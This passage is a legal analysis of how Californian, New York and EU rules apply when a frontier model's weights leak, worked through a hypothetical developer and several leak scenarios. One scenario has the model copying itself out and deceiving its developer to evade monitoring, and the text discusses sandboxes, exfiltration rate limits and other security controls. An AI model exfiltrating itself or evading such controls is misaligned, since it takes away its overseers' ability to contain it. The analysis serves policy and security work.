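Someone who fine-tuned a leaked copy with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. On thezvi's reading, the original developer stayed responsible for anything cheaper. But the final wording, apparently through a drafting slip, covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy whose refusals someone had cheaply removed, which is the most likely change after a leak.

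### What Fernhill might have had to pay

For a first violation, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later violation up to 30%. For Fernhill, with $200 million of computing power, the limits are:

- first violation: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million
- later violation: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

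These penalties would have been available only for violations from the start of 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests without endangering anyone could still have faced a court order to comply, but not these penalties.

The list includes theft of property. If Fernhill's careless security let hackers steal the weights, its violation caused a theft of its own property. This literally meets the condition, even if nobody ever misuses the model. However, a court might have been reluctant to fine a company over its own loss and decided that the legislature meant other people's property.

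The Attorney General would then have had to prove an imminent threat to the public, which is harder when nobody has finished testing the model. Fernhill's failure to test for biological weapons might have helped it, at least until the state had somebody run those tests on a leaked copy.

The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, with no percentage limit. Those damages would depend on Fernhill's role in the harm, because the bill covered only harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's activities. Because the list includes storage, harm done with badly guarded weights could count. But the bill lists storage and release separately, which gives Fernhill another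 reason to argue that losing weights from storage is not releasing them.

The bill listed four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models
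- how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

These factors concerned "reasonable care", while the cybersecurity duty required "reasonable" protections, but a court would probably have applied the factors to both. In variant B, a court applying them would have considered whether Fernhill's protocol limited who could copy the full weights, whether staff followed that limit, and what Fernhill's competitors did. This last comparison might have protected Fernhill if the whole industry guarded its weights poorly. Unlike the GDPR in the Bulgarian case, the bill did not require the developer to prove that its security was adequate, so the Attorney General would have had to prove that it was inadequate.

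In variant D, the bill would also have voided a contract clause that made the researcher take over Fernhill's liability under the bill in return for access to the model.

### The debate over custody and open models

Supporters saw theft as one of the dangers that justified the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) reports that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that developers needed tight security to keep hackers from compromising these models. The committee added that seven leading companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. On this view, the bill would mostly have made an existing voluntary commitment mandatory.

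Critics wrote mainly about weights that developers publish deliberately. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder to publish weights. It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The Assembly committee answered by narrowing the shutdown duty, and it explained that the capability could sit in the hardware that trains or runs a model. Later amendments narrowed the duty further. The main changes that bear on leaks were these:

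| | Before the June 2024 amendments | June 2024 amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Prevent unauthorized access, including theft, accidental release or escape of weights from the developer's "custody" | Prevent unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model and the derivatives the developer controls | The same, with "reasonable" protections |
| When testing was due | On completing training, unless the model had an exemption | Before any use, or before making the model available for commercial or public use | Before any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, or before making the model available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use |
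| What a shutdown had to stop | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only the models and derivatives the developer controls |

The amendments that freed open-model developers from having to shut down copies held by other people also freed companies that lost control of their weights from having to shut down the lost copies. thezvi defended the result against critics who said the bill would ban open models, but conceded that being unable to shut down a dangerous model could be a serious problem for the world.

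The June amendments also removed the clearest words about leaks from the security duty. The committee described its smaller wording changes only as clarifying the bill's scope and requirements. In variant A, the deletion makes no difference, because hackers gain unauthorized access. In variant B, the employee had permission to open the file, so Fernhill could have argued that nobody gained unauthorized access to its systems. The likely reply is that the strangers who downloaded the weights had no permission.

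The change in when testing was required mattered more. Under the earlier text, a developer had to test a model once training was complete, whether or not it planned to release the model. A company that left a finished model untested for a year would have been in breach before any theft. The June version required testing before a developer used the model or made it available, but its wording was so broad that running the tests could itself count as a use that required testing first. Anthropic (2024) complained in July about a similar "catch-22" for outside testers. The final bill solved this by exempting training and reasonable evaluation, but the exemption also created a period in which weights could leak before any assessment was due.

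Howard's more basic objection was that no developer could show a published model to be safe, because anyone can alter it. He thought that requiring developers to do so before release would block the largest open models altogether. The legislature kept its rules on models but softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" against critical harm to "reasonable care". This was a real concession, but a developer who could not publish a dangerous model with reasonable care would still have had to withhold it.

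Anthropic also wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed precautions beforehand. The legislature largely accepted this for fines, which is why the bill required harm or an imminent threat before a company could be fined. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) welcomed the amended bill's incentives but remained concerned about enforcement before harm. Anthropic had also asked to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people responding to an incident, but the legislature did not agree. For a weight leak, 15 days seems too long, because the state might need to warn hospitals or power companies while copies were still spreading. A brief first report would not have taken much time away from the response.

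Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied in a California Senate press release that the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. None of Newsom's stated reasons concerned leaks, but his point about smaller models applies to them, since a stolen model that specialises in biology could be dangerous and still fall below the bill's threshold. His point about settings is harder to apply, because a developer whose weights have leaked cannot know or choose where people will run them.

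## New York's RAISE Act, as passed and as rewritten

New York passed a bill on the largest AI models in June 2025 and had replaced almost all of it by the following spring. The original is bill S6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite is bill S8828, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

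The June bill was due to take effect ninety days after the governor first signed it, so by a literal count it was in force for about eight days in March 2026 before the rewrite postponed it. Nobody is known to have enforced it. It is still relevant because its wording made carelessness with weights look like deployment, and the legislature then removed that wording.

### "Foreseeably available"

The June bill defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties" for use, modification or copying. It made exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Its thresholds for a frontier model were roughly those of SB 1047, so Fernhill's model would have qualified.

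The June bill applies "foreseeably" to a model's availability, whereas SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, applied it to the model's public use, so a developer could argue that the word only widened the audience. Under the June wording, a company that leaves its weights in an open folder has made them foreseeably available, whatever it intended. This is close to the fault reading of "release". But the verb is still "make", so Fernhill could argue in variant A that it did not make the weights available to hackers who had to break through sound defences.

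Other provisions support the act reading. The bill banned deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and "doing so" most naturally refers to something a developer decides to do. The duty to keep test records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, is as hard to apply to a leak as it was in SB 1047. On balance, a court would probably have treated variant C as a deployment and variant A as a theft.

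No clause directly required the developer to run tests. But before deploying a model, the developer had to implement and publish a written safety and security protocol that described its testing procedure in detail, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It is hard to see how a company could implement a testing procedure without running the tests. If Fernhill's protocol included tests for biological weapons, Fernhill would have been in breach as soon as it deployed the model without running them. The developer had to record its tests only "as and when reasonably possible", which might excuse a failure to record a test but would hardly excuse a failure to run it.

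### A security duty that started late

The protocol also had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access, including by "sophisticated actors". Developers had to meet this requirement only by the time they deployed a model, whereas SB 1047 had required protection before training began. A developer training its first frontier model could therefore have kept the weights on a badly secured server for months without violating the June bill.

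For a leak during that time, the security duty therefore depended on the meaning of "deploy". The protections had to be in place before deployment, so a careless developer had broken the security duty only if the leak itself counted as a deployment.

There were two ways around this. Internal use counted as deployment, as it did under SB 1047, so the protocol was due before Fernhill's engineers began writing company software with the model. A developer that had already deployed an earlier frontier model would also have had a protocol for the "frontier models within the large developer's control", which could include a newer one still in testing. Neither would have helped with a leak midway through a first training run, when the model might still have been below the threshold and the company might not yet have counted as a large developer.

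The reporting duty applied whether or not a model had been deployed. A large developer had to report the theft, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights to the state's Attorney General and homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of the incident or having good reason to believe it had happened. However, a report was required only if the incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Fernhill has tested whether its model can help with cyberattacks, so a bad result would make the leak reportable. It has no results on biological weapons, so it could say that it had no evidence of that risk. A developer that tests less can therefore more easily justify not reporting a leak.

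### Harm by an intervening human actor

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

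People who misuse leaked weights stand between the developer and the harm, and the definition had a clause about them. Harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted counted as the result of the developer's activities only if it met all three of these conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities
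- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it

Suppose somebody downloads Fernhill's model from the file-sharing network and uses it to make a biological weapon. Whether Fernhill's activities were a substantial factor depends on how much the model helped. The second condition is harder to meet, because "probable" is stricter than "possible". Strangers will probably take weights left in an open folder, but very few of them will want a weapon. The Attorney General could answer that, with thousands of downloads, at least one dangerous user was likely. The third condition expressly mentions security measures, so it fits leaks well. In variant C, closing the folder would have prevented both the leak and the harm. In variant A, Fernhill could say that no reasonable measure would have stopped a foreign state.

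The clause mattered because the ban on risky deployment, the duty to have safeguards and the definition of a reportable incident all used the term "critical harm". The clause resembles a rule about who pays for harm, but the bill gave victims no right to sue and let the Attorney General seek only penalties and court orders.

Under this condition, a careful developer whose weights were stolen could have argued that it did not need to report the theft. If it could not reasonably have prevented the thieves' misuse, that misuse would not be critical harm, so the theft would not have raised the risk of critical harm. The likely reply is that the condition also covers mitigation and design. Fernhill, for example, might have left dangerous biology out of the training data. Still, a state that wants early warning of stolen weights should not make that warning depend on whether the developer was at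 fault.

### The rewrite

In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment follows California's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed this shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

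In the amended Act, deploying a model means making it "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The legislature removed the word "foreseeably" and no longer counts use alone as deployment. It also excluded making a model available to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so sending the weights to an outside tester in variant D would not be a deployment. Under the June bill, the state could at least have argued that the researcher's leak was a foreseeable result of the handover, but that argument is now much weaker.

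A court could treat the deletion of "foreseeably" as a sign that the legislature wanted only deliberate releases to count. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the legislature was mainly copying California's definition and may not have considered leaks. The duty to publish a transparency report is better evidence. A developer must publish this report, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If a theft were a deployment, Fernhill would have had to publish the report by the time the hackers made the model available, which a theft victim could not do.

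The rewritten act drops both the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk and the separate duty to have appropriate safeguards. DLA Piper (2025) had expected the ban to go but was unsure whether the duty would survive. The testing mandate now requires only that a large developer's transparency report summarise the catastrophic risk assessments called for by the developer's own written framework, along with their results.

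### Promises about unreleased weights

The amended Act calls this document a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with it. The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, managing the risks of using its models internally, and "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

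For leaks, this improves on the June bill in two ways. The duty applies even before deployment, so it covers the months when a finished model is still being tested. It also covers transfers by "internal or external parties", which addresses variant B more directly than the older wording about unauthorized access.

"Unreleased" appears to describe the weights, not the product. If customers can use a model only through a website, its weights are still unreleased, and the developer would presumably still have to guard them. The Act may not cover weights early in training, because it defines model weights as parameters of a frontier model, and a model may not count as one until its training has passed 10^26 operations.

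The Act does not specify how good the security must be. Fernhill could promise that no single employee can ever copy the complete weights, in which case variant B would almost certainly prove a breach. Or it could promise to use industry-standard access controls, and the Attorney General would have to show what those were and how Fernhill fell short of them. A lawyer who wanted to avoid fines would recommend the second promise, although the first is more useful to the public. Developers must describe their practices in detail, which limits this vagueness but does not force them to adopt strong practices. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the Californian bill, states plainly that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

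A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a promise, and its weights could leak before the public learned of the change.

The case for this approach is that security practice changes faster than statutes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. This is persuasive for dangerous-capability tests, where nobody agrees yet on the right methods, but less so for keeping a file safe. Governments and banks have long protected valuable files against insiders and hackers, and a legislature could have required reasonable protection, as SB 1047 did, without specifying any technique.

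### When somebody must be hurt first

The amended Act keeps the 72-hour deadline but narrows what a developer must report. Unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This limit came from California's definition, which New York's closely matches. According to the committee's analysis, California had limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, to address opponents' concerns.

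So Fernhill need not tell the state on the evening when thousands of people have its model. The duty would arise if the leak later injured somebody, or if it led to a catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Act also sets a 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a leak that is about to hurt somebody does not count as one until the injury happens.

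Variant E may be an exception. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fernhill might therefore have to report the incident if its model hid its actions while copying itself out, but might not if the model used access that somebody had carelessly left open.

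Even when the duty arises, a developer may have trouble knowing it, because it cannot monitor leaked copies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul had promised in her memo that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. S8828 contains no such sentence, though it lets developers amend their reports.

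### Three leaks under both texts

The amended Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Assume that Fernhill is one of them, that its staff had not yet used the model for company work, and that its framework promises access controls on stored weights.

| | Variant A: foreign hackers | Variant C: open storage folder | Variant F: staged leak |
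|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2025 bill** | | | |
| Deployed? | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if the state proves the plan |
| Security duty broken? | Probably not yet due | Probably | Yes |
| Report due? | Within 72 hours, if the leak shows a higher risk of critical harm | Same | Same, if the leak counts as a listed incident |
| Maximum for a first violation | $10 million, but a violation is unlikely | $10 million | $10 million |
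| **Amended Act** | | | |
| Deployed? | No | Probably not | Yes, if the state proves the plan |
| Security promise broken? | Only if Fernhill departed from its framework | Almost certainly | Yes, unless the managers' consent made the transfer authorized |
| Report due? | Only after death, injury or catastrophe | Same | Only after a catastrophe, if the transfer was authorized |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million, if it broke its framework | $1 million | $1 million |

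It is a close call whether Variant C counts as deployment under the amended Act. As in the case about the lost patient records, the answer may depend on whether the engineer opened the folder or only failed to close it. But the answer now matters less, because the open folder violates the framework either way.

In Variant F, Fernhill committed a violation whether its managers deny authorizing the transfer or admit they wanted it. In the first case, the company failed to secure its weights as it promised in its framework. In the second, it deployed the model without the required transparency report. Fernhill may also have made a false statement if it kept telling the public that it was following its framework.

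The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer on four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. After an ordinary leak, usually only breach of the framework will be available. The transparency report is not due until deployment, a company that believed its security was sound has a good-faith defence to a charge of false statement, and there is no incident to report until somebody is hurt. Davis Polk's summary of the Act lists implementing, publishing and "adhering" to a framework as duties of large developers, and liability for a leak will depend almost entirely on the duty to adhere.

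The fines are small for a company of Fernhill's size. The $1 million cap for a first violation is 0.5% of what Fernhill spent on computing power and at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The cap for each later violation is $3 million, down from $30 million in the June bill. One leak might involve several promises broken at the same time, but it is unclear whether a court would count one as the first violation and the rest as later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation by the same company, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Neither New York text sets that condition for its fines.

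A smaller Fernhill would owe no penalties under these provisions. The June bill defined large developers by their spending on computing power, so it covered a young company with an expensive model and no customers. The amended Act defines them by revenue instead. A developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework and isn't subject to the Attorney General's penalties. Such a company may well be an easier target for thieves.

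Both texts also preserve the developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor is responsible for any harm. In variant A, Fernhill would blame the hackers. That argument does not give Fernhill immunity, and it does not answer a charge that Fernhill ignored its own framework, since Fernhill broke its promise to follow the framework whether or not the hackers are to blame for the harm. The argument might still lower the fine, which depends on how severe the violation was.

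### California, the new regulator and Washington

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so it would cover a leak in December 2026, before New York's law takes effect. The two laws treat leaks alike in most respects, but California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and caps penalties at $1 million, even for later violations. Because both laws require a report only after a leak causes harm, the warning already comes late, and California's longer deadline delays it further.

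California's SB 53 has one advantage over New York's S8828 in variant F. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities that their company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. S8828 has no comparable protection. An employee who knew that Fernhill's managers had planned the leak might be the only source of proof.

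New York's advantage is its regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no such broad power, and that New York's department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office could plausibly require developers to report every theft of frontier weights, even if no one was hurt. It could not so easily classify a theft as a deployment, because the legislature has already defined "deployment."

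The office began registering large developers on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that a new unit under Attorney General Letitia James would lead enforcement. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) had reported in September that Hochul was looking for ways to build on the Act.

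No court challenge to the Act appears to have been filed by early December 2026, but the Act is vulnerable to one. Trump's order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws possible prime targets. Congress could also preempt them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The proposal was still a discussion draft in November, according to StateScoop. If Congress adopted that wording, the duty to protect unreleased weights would be an obvious candidate for preemption, since it applies mainly while a company is still developing a model.

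## The EU AI Act and the security chapter of its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires both testing and security measures, and its maximum fines are far higher than New York's or California's. But lawyers disagree about whether these requirements cover a model that its developer has not yet put on the market, such as the one Fernhill lost.

### The Act, the code and the guidelines

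The Act's strictest rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models that can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. New York and California set their thresholds ten times higher, so Fernhill's model easily qualifies. Under the Act's Article 55, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

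- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, marketing or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

The Act's recitals, published on the European Commission's website, explain its aims but do not create duties. *Recital 114* calls for model evaluations, particularly before a model is first placed on the market. *Recital 115* includes accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers that cybersecurity should address, so the drafters considered leaks and treated them as a security matter.

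The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these broad duties into specific measures and sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Meta refused to sign it, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

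The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In them, the Commission promises to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and says it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. We assume that Fernhill has signed the code.

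### Whether a leak puts a model on the market

Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The product liability directive's definition is nearly the same, and a theft falls outside both definitions for the same reason.

The Commission's examples are less clear. One is the first upload of a model to a public site from which people in the Union can download it. A regulator could argue that this covers the miqu files on Hugging Face, since the example does not specify who uploads the model. That argument should fail, because the Commission adds that its examples must follow the Act's definitions, and a customer's employee who posts files without permission is not conducting the developer's business.

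Miqu better fits another example of placing a model on the market, in which a company copies the model onto a customer's own infrastructure for the first time. If today's rules had applied, Mistral would probably have placed its model on the market when the first European customer received the weights, before the leak. In variant D, the result depends on why the researcher had access. A customer with early access is part of the market, but an outside tester probably is not, because the code generally requires independent evaluators to examine a model before it is placed on the market. Companies couldn't meet that requirement if giving evaluators access counted as placing the model on the market.

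The deadlines also make it hard to treat a theft as placing a model on the market. A signatory must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and a company can't know in advance when a theft will happen. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. If a theft counted, a company whose model was stolen in July 2025 could have launched it that September and claimed two extra years to comply.

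Variants A, B, C and E are therefore very unlikely to count as placing the model on the market. The open folder in variant C was an engineer's mistake, which is hardly a commercial supply, though it is a closer case under the American phrase "make available". Variant F probably counts if the Commission can prove that managers wanted the weights to circulate for the company's benefit.

If a start-up builds an app on Fernhill's leaked model and sells it in the EU, the Commission would probably treat the start-up as the model's provider, by analogy with its guidance on models that a developer has kept out of Europe. The Act, however, defines a provider as someone who developed the model or had it developed. Someone who fine-tunes a leaked copy normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original's training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with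 10^26. Almost nobody who downloads the file will use that much, so possibly no one will have to finish the tests that Fernhill started.

### Models still in the laboratory

If the leak did not place the model on the market, Fernhill has a second defence, which covers security as well as testing. Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO's collection of AI laws, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The only exception is testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from these provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On that reading, the Act did not require Fernhill to have tested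 or secured the model when the weights leaked.

The European Commission takes the broader view that a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities, and that providers must assess risks throughout that lifecycle. Recital 115 takes a similar approach to cybersecurity, but adds the qualifier "if appropriate". The best argument for the Commission's view is Article 52, which requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. A company can learn this before training starts, and it would be odd to require notice of a model that the Act did not otherwise cover until its launch.

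One way to reconcile the texts is to apply the duties retroactively once a company markets a model, so that the Commission could examine how the company guarded the weights during training. But after a leak, this would give Fernhill a perverse incentive to cancel the launch, because it would be answerable for its earlier carelessness only if it launched the model and so became its provider.

Storage is a normal part of developing a model, which weakens the argument that Article 2(8) exempts activities and that storing a finished file is neither research nor testing. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act's definition would still exclude unmarketed models. On the wording alone, companies have the stronger case. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a security duty that starts at launch would not cover the months before it, when a leak would do the most damage to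 testing.

Two facts could take Fernhill outside the exemption whichever reading is right. The first is internal use. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. If Fernhill's engineers had been using the model to write software for customers, the tests may have been due weeks before the leak. The Commission's rule is narrower than SB 1047's rule on internal use.

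The other is an earlier launch. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as one model. If Fernhill had already sold a version from that run, the leaked version would be part of a model already on the market, and Article 2(8) would be much harder to invoke. Fernhill's customers have never used any version, but companies that release frequent updates could easily be in this position.

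Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Fernhill cannot use this exemption because it built the model to sell.

Companies that sign the code accept that they should manage risks during development, before a model is marketed, but the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code. If Article 2(8) protects Fernhill, its promises under the code may therefore be unenforceable through the AI Act while the model stays off the market. In New York, by contrast, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own published framework.

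### How a signatory must guard its weights

Commitment 6 requires protection against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" throughout the model lifecycle. Under the code, a leak therefore counts as a release, but this does not help prove a breach of the testing mandate, which depends on the model being placed on the market.

Each signatory must write a Security Goal that identifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects. The code's benchmark for non-state outsiders is a group of roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. If such a group stole Fernhill's weights, the theft would be strong evidence, but not automatic proof, that Fernhill's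 security was inadequate.

The foreign state in variant A can spend far more than €1 million. The code does not name states, whereas SB 1047 required protection against attackers with significant resources. Fernhill must plan for a state attacker only if it should expect one. But the code directs signatories to consider their models' current and expected capabilities, and a company that has built one of the world's most capable models should expect states to be interested in it.

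The definition of insider threats covers most of the other variants. It includes disgruntled employees, senior management, industrial spies who have joined the company, models that copy themselves out, and "accidental model leakage". Because accidents are included, Fernhill cannot answer a complaint about variant C by pointing out that nobody attacked the company. The mention of senior management also covers variant F, at least in principle, since the company must guard its weights against its own executives.

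Samwald and colleagues list the security measures in Appendix 4. For weights that the developer has not released, they include:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when anyone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys kept in dedicated hardware
- access only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months
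- background checks on staff and contractors who may be able to read or change the weights
- sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to stop a model from reaching other systems

The register must include copies at every location, which matters for cases like Fireworks AI, where another company held the weights. Another measure limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. If a system can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the model takes 140 days, which gives the company time to notice.

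A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may introduce the protections in stages as the model becomes more capable. This flexibility is reasonable, but if the weights leaked halfway through training, Fernhill could argue that some protections were not yet due. That argument is much weaker if training has finished, as in the example.

| Variant | Did Fernhill place the model on the market? | Main question about its security under the code |
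|---|---|---|
| A: foreign hackers | No | Should the Security Goal have included states? |
| B: employee posts weights | Very unlikely | Could one person copy the whole file without setting off an alert? |
| C: open storage folder | Very unlikely | Why were readable weights in a folder without access controls? |
| D: researcher passes weights on | Probably, if the researcher was a customer; probably not, if a tester | Did Fernhill track and control the researcher's copy? |
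| E: model copies itself | No | Was the sandbox adequate? |
| F: staged leak | Probably, if the Commission proves the plan | Could managers switch off the protections unnoticed? |

The code's reporting rule covers leaks much better than the American ones do. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including exfiltration of the weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. The rule applies even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California's and New York's current laws require a report only after someone has been. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the breach is resolved, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

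The deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach. That wording fits variant E well, but it applies less clearly to variant A, where hackers caused the breach and the model was only what they took. The European Commission removes most of this doubt by interpreting the Act's own reporting duty to cover exfiltration and cyberattacks related to the model, so Fernhill would be unwise not to report the breach.

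The AI Office learns the details of a company's security much later, from the Model Report, which also contains the test results and is due by the time the company places the model on the market. A model that leaks during testing may not have a report yet. But the office should already have Fernhill's general safety framework, which the company had to approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and share within five more business days. A regulator could therefore compare the leak with Fernhill's plans, though only in outline.

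### When weights are "publicly available for download"

Two sentences in Commitment 6 create a problem when a model's weights leak. One exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of "at least one model for which the parameters are publicly available for download". The other ends the duty to protect a model when its parameters "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Parameters here include the weights.

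Both rules make sense for open-weight models. Encrypting a file that the developer has published is pointless, and a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But anyone can also download Fernhill's leaked model. If leaked copies count, Fernhill no longer has to protect the model, because it failed to prevent the leak. Every signatory with a weaker model is also exempt, even if it had nothing to do with the leak.

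Suppose a rival, Marlow, has a model slightly weaker than Fernhill's but stronger than any open model. Before the leak, Marlow must guard its model against the ten professionals. The day after Fernhill's weights appear on the file-sharing network, Marlow could claim an exemption from all of Commitment 6. If the leaked model were more capable, more companies could claim the exemption.

Because the Commission treats later versions from the same training run as one model, Fernhill might also claim that the leak of an early version ended its duty to guard a later and more dangerous one. The code's glossary helps to avoid this bad result. It defines references to a model as meaning the relevant version as the context requires, so the loss of one version need not end protection for another.

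Fernhill's own duty to protect the model ends when its weights are "made" publicly available or securely deleted. "Made" suggests a decision by the developer, and deletion is also something the developer does, so a theft would not seem to end the duty. This is the act reading of "release" again, but here it works against the developer, because Fernhill would still have to protect the model after losing a copy. Even on the opposite reading, the leak would end the duty only from that day on and would not excuse the security failures that allowed it.

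Marlow's exemption is harder to rule out. The sentence about weaker models uses "are publicly available", without "made", so Marlow can argue that the drafters meant any availability, however it came about. But Samwald and colleagues use the same phrase elsewhere for a developer's choice to publish weights, as in a passage that suggests not making a model's parameters publicly available for download at first. The code also requires every commitment to be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so one unauthorised release should not end the rule against such releases for a whole industry.

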